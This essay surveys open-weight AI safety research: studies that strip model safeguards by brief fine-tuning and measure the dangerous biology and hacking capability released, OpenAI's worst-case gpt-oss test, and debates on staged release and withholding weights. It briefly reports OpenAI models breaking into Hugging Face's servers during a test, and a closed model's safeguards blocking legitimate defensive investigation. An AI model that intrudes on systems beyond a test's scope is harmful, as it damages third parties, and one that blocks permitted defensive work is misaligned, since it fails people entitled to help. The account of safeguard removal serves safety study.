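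The table gives the biology results for Llama after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to help with. The last column gives the safety gap, which is the model's capability after its safeguards are removed minus its capability before. The gaps are calculated by multiplying the reported accuracy and compliance figures.

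| Parameters | Accuracy after removal | Compliance as released | Compliance after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning these models took between 8 and 24 steps, and a machine with eight graphics processors was enough even for the largest. Removing the safeguards was therefore easy at every size, but how much capability this released varied with size. The larger models also lost less of their general usefulness. On harmless trivia questions, the smallest model's quality score fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest model's fell from 97% to 92%.

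The gap is an imperfect measure of danger because it also depends on how well the released model refuses. The 70-billion-parameter model was more dangerous than the 8-billion-parameter model after its safeguards were removed, but its gap was smaller because it already complied with 18% of requests at release. In the Qwen family, the gap widened from 0.41 at 7 billion parameters to 0.60 at 72 billion, mostly because the larger model refused more often at release. Capability after removal rose only from 0.74 to 0.77.

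Expected harm depends more on a model's capability after its safeguards are removed than on the gap. That capability rose from 0.33 in the smallest Llama model to 0.68 in the largest. Only about half of the increase came from greater knowledge. The rest came from the larger model complying more often after the attack, which may partly reflect the training settings.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two scores gives only a proxy. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. A model that knew nothing but complied with everything would still score 0.25 by guessing. The study also covered only models with ordinary safeguards, so its results don't show how much dangerous information a more capable model would provide if its developer had filtered its training data.

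They found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models' dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed. Testing only the released version would have missed nearly all of the growth in the table.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They first trained a version that refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods and didn't publish the resulting weights.

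The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below "High".

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two performed about equally on average. The retrained model did better than human experts at answering long written questions about biological threats, but worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

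The model scored below o3 on every hacking test. When the team placed models in simulated computer networks without hints, none completed an attack. The extra training made little difference, mostly because the model failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

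The second comparison was with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one existing model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained those competitors, so the scores probably understate what an attacker could already do with them. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either subject.

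These results supported release because the model was too weak to be very dangerous even with its refusals gone, so OpenAI's case didn't depend on tamper resistance. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training included about twice as much biological data. The filter therefore seems to have given little protection.

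The model was well below the High threshold in hacking but only slightly below it in biology, where OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High the month before. The team also thought they might have underestimated the model's potential, for example because they never trained it on the documents that the filter had removed. A developer can use the same argument for its next model only if that model also stays below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually cross it, and say that safe releases will then require new approaches, including training methods that make models resist tampering.

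### Attackers with more to spend

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, while *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* assumed a budget of $10,000. Stopping an attacker with $1 million for three years requires a higher scaling exponent. If removal costs $200 at 7 billion parameters and only hardware gets cheaper, the required exponent rises from 2.1 to 4.1 at 70 billion parameters, and from 1.1 to 2.1 at 700 billion. The highest exponent in the experiments so far is about 1.8.

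More capable models probably attract richer attackers. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. A model that only drafts phishing emails saves such a group little. If a model could break into networks unaided, it might replace a whole team, and the group could justify spending as much on removing the safeguard as it would have spent on the team.

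But a safeguard only has to withstand attacks that cost less than training an equivalent model. A million dollars would pay for pretraining a *Deep Ignorance* model about 13 times. The attackers with the largest budgets are governments with their own AI programmes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his greatest worry is an authoritarian state building more powerful models than the United States has, perhaps in secret. Safeguards in open-weight models would not affect a state's ability to do this.

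Tamper resistance is aimed at people who can afford to retrain a model but can't afford to build one. As frontier models get more expensive to train, that group grows to include better-funded attackers. This is a reason to expect the standard for tamper resistance to rise even if attackers' budgets stay the same.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capabilities of closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. The more recent estimates mentioned earlier range from 4 to 12 months.

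News from 2026 fits the shorter estimates. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the leading American models. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Mythos Preview in hacking by about five months. Amodei attributes part of this narrowing gap to large-scale distillation from stronger models, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

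The lag matters for the argument OpenAI made in 2025. In July of that year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If open-weight models were 4 to 12 months behind, they would have matched it between November 2025 and July 2026. This is a rough inference, because the lag in biology may differ from the lag in general performance. But it suggests that developers of the leading open-weight models can no longer assume their models are too weak to misuse.

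With a shorter lag, developers will need a strong safeguard sooner and everyone else will have less time to prepare, but no safeguard becomes easier to remove.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

A developer that isn't at the front can still argue that its release changes very little. On this view, the harm that counts is

added harm = harm possible with the new model − harm possible without it.

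If an equally capable model without effective safeguards is already available, releasing a new model adds almost no harm, and strengthening its safeguards protects almost nobody. Thinking Machines used this reasoning when it released Inkling, which it says isn't among the most capable models. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It regards matching existing models as necessary but not sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to accept images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

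The weakness of this test is that its baseline rises with each more dangerous release. Suppose 20 developers release models in turn, each 5% more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added little danger, but the final model is about 2.7 times as dangerous as the one that existed before the first release. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it compared it with existing models that were far more capable than those available to OpenAI a year earlier.

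In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach also relied on an internal framework with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. A developer that judges a release by the risk it adds to existing models therefore depends on the decisions of its least careful competitor.

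People who judge releases this way accept that tampering is getting harder to prevent, but they question how much that matters for a particular release. Their argument is strong for a model that follows others with similar abilities, but it doesn't apply to a model that would be the first to offer a dangerous ability to anyone who downloads it.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also open a model gradually. Thinking Machines suggests monitored access through the company's own servers, fine-tuning on those servers, and early access for vetted defenders. The company would widen access only when the evidence supports it. The UK AI Security Institute likewise describes a continuum from fully closed to fully open, where a developer can watch how people use the model before opening it further.

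A developer can reverse every stage except the last, so it can discover misuse while it can still stop it. The safety of the last stage depends on what has changed in the meantime. Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to release today can become less risky as the world becomes better prepared. For example, if software companies have fixed the flaws a model can find, removing its safeguards does less harm.

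That is the reverse of the usual worry, that time helps the attacker. A developer that waits a year gains only if defences improve faster than the cost of an attack falls. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that people need access to capable models to build defences against them, but expanding access increases the number of people who could misuse them.

Staged release makes tamper resistance less important before the last stage, and perhaps afterward if the delay has been useful. It doesn't change how hard tamper resistance is to achieve.

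### Arming the defenders

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July with more than 200 signatories, makes the strongest claim for openness. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to threats.

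An incident that month supports them. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test of the models' hacking abilities. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, though giving vetted security teams special access to a closed model would have solved the same problem.

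Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, arguing that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics within a week.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to produce Covid vaccines showed. The letter's argument is about computer security and doesn't address this example.

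In most of the letter, the signatories dispute only the importance of tamper resistance. But they also say that open models let a broad community find weaknesses and develop better safeguards, which, if true, would make protection less difficult. Amodei disputes this too. So far, outside researchers have been very good at finding weaknesses in open-weight defences, which supports the first part of the claim, but no one can repair the copies already in circulation. It is also possible to support open weights and take the problem seriously. One signatory, the research group EleutherAI, helped produce the *Deep Ignorance* work on data filtering.

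### Protection outside the model

Someone who has removed a safeguard still has to turn the model's help into harm. If Q is the chance that they succeed, the expected harm becomes

P × Q × H.

Screening DNA orders reduces Q. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants before producing it, so someone with a dangerous design might still be unable to obtain the material. If screening stopped 90% of attempts to order dangerous DNA, it would reduce expected harm as much as a safeguard that cut P by 90%. It would do so for every model, including stolen models and those whose safeguards failed years ago.

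Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening of DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity standards for operators of critical infrastructure such as energy grids. Screening helps only against attacks that depend on ordered DNA, however, and a more capable model might help an attacker evade it. Defences outside the model might therefore also need to become stronger as models become more capable.

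The Lawfare article that favours cybersecurity over guardrails goes further and argues that safeguards in models are largely the wrong focus. It assumes that tamper resistance is difficult and argues that less should depend on it. But Özcan and colleagues list better safeguards first among three lines of defence and think it is far too early to dismiss them, despite the failures so far. Their position fits the arithmetic better, since P, Q and H are multiplied together and lowering any of them reduces the total.

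### Withholding the most capable weights

The remaining option is not to publish some weights, which the UK AI Security Institute calls a strong defence against many of the risks. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and suggest that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Papadatos says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

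Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for risks in hacking, biology and alignment. He thinks these tests should show whether an open model poses more risk and whether its developer can reduce it. A model that failed because people could easily remove its safeguards would presumably have to stay closed.

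Supporters of withholding accept that tamper resistance is difficult, and their case gets stronger the more difficult it is. They can still expect it to become easier. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The UK AI Security Institute names training data curation and full-access audits as among the most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. In these audits, testers with full access to the model retrain it as an attacker would before the developer decides whether to release it.

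The main objection is that one developer's restraint doesn't bind the others. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing any safety framework.

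Some participants in this debate also have a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if competitors' weights stayed private. Many signatories of the industry letter sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models.
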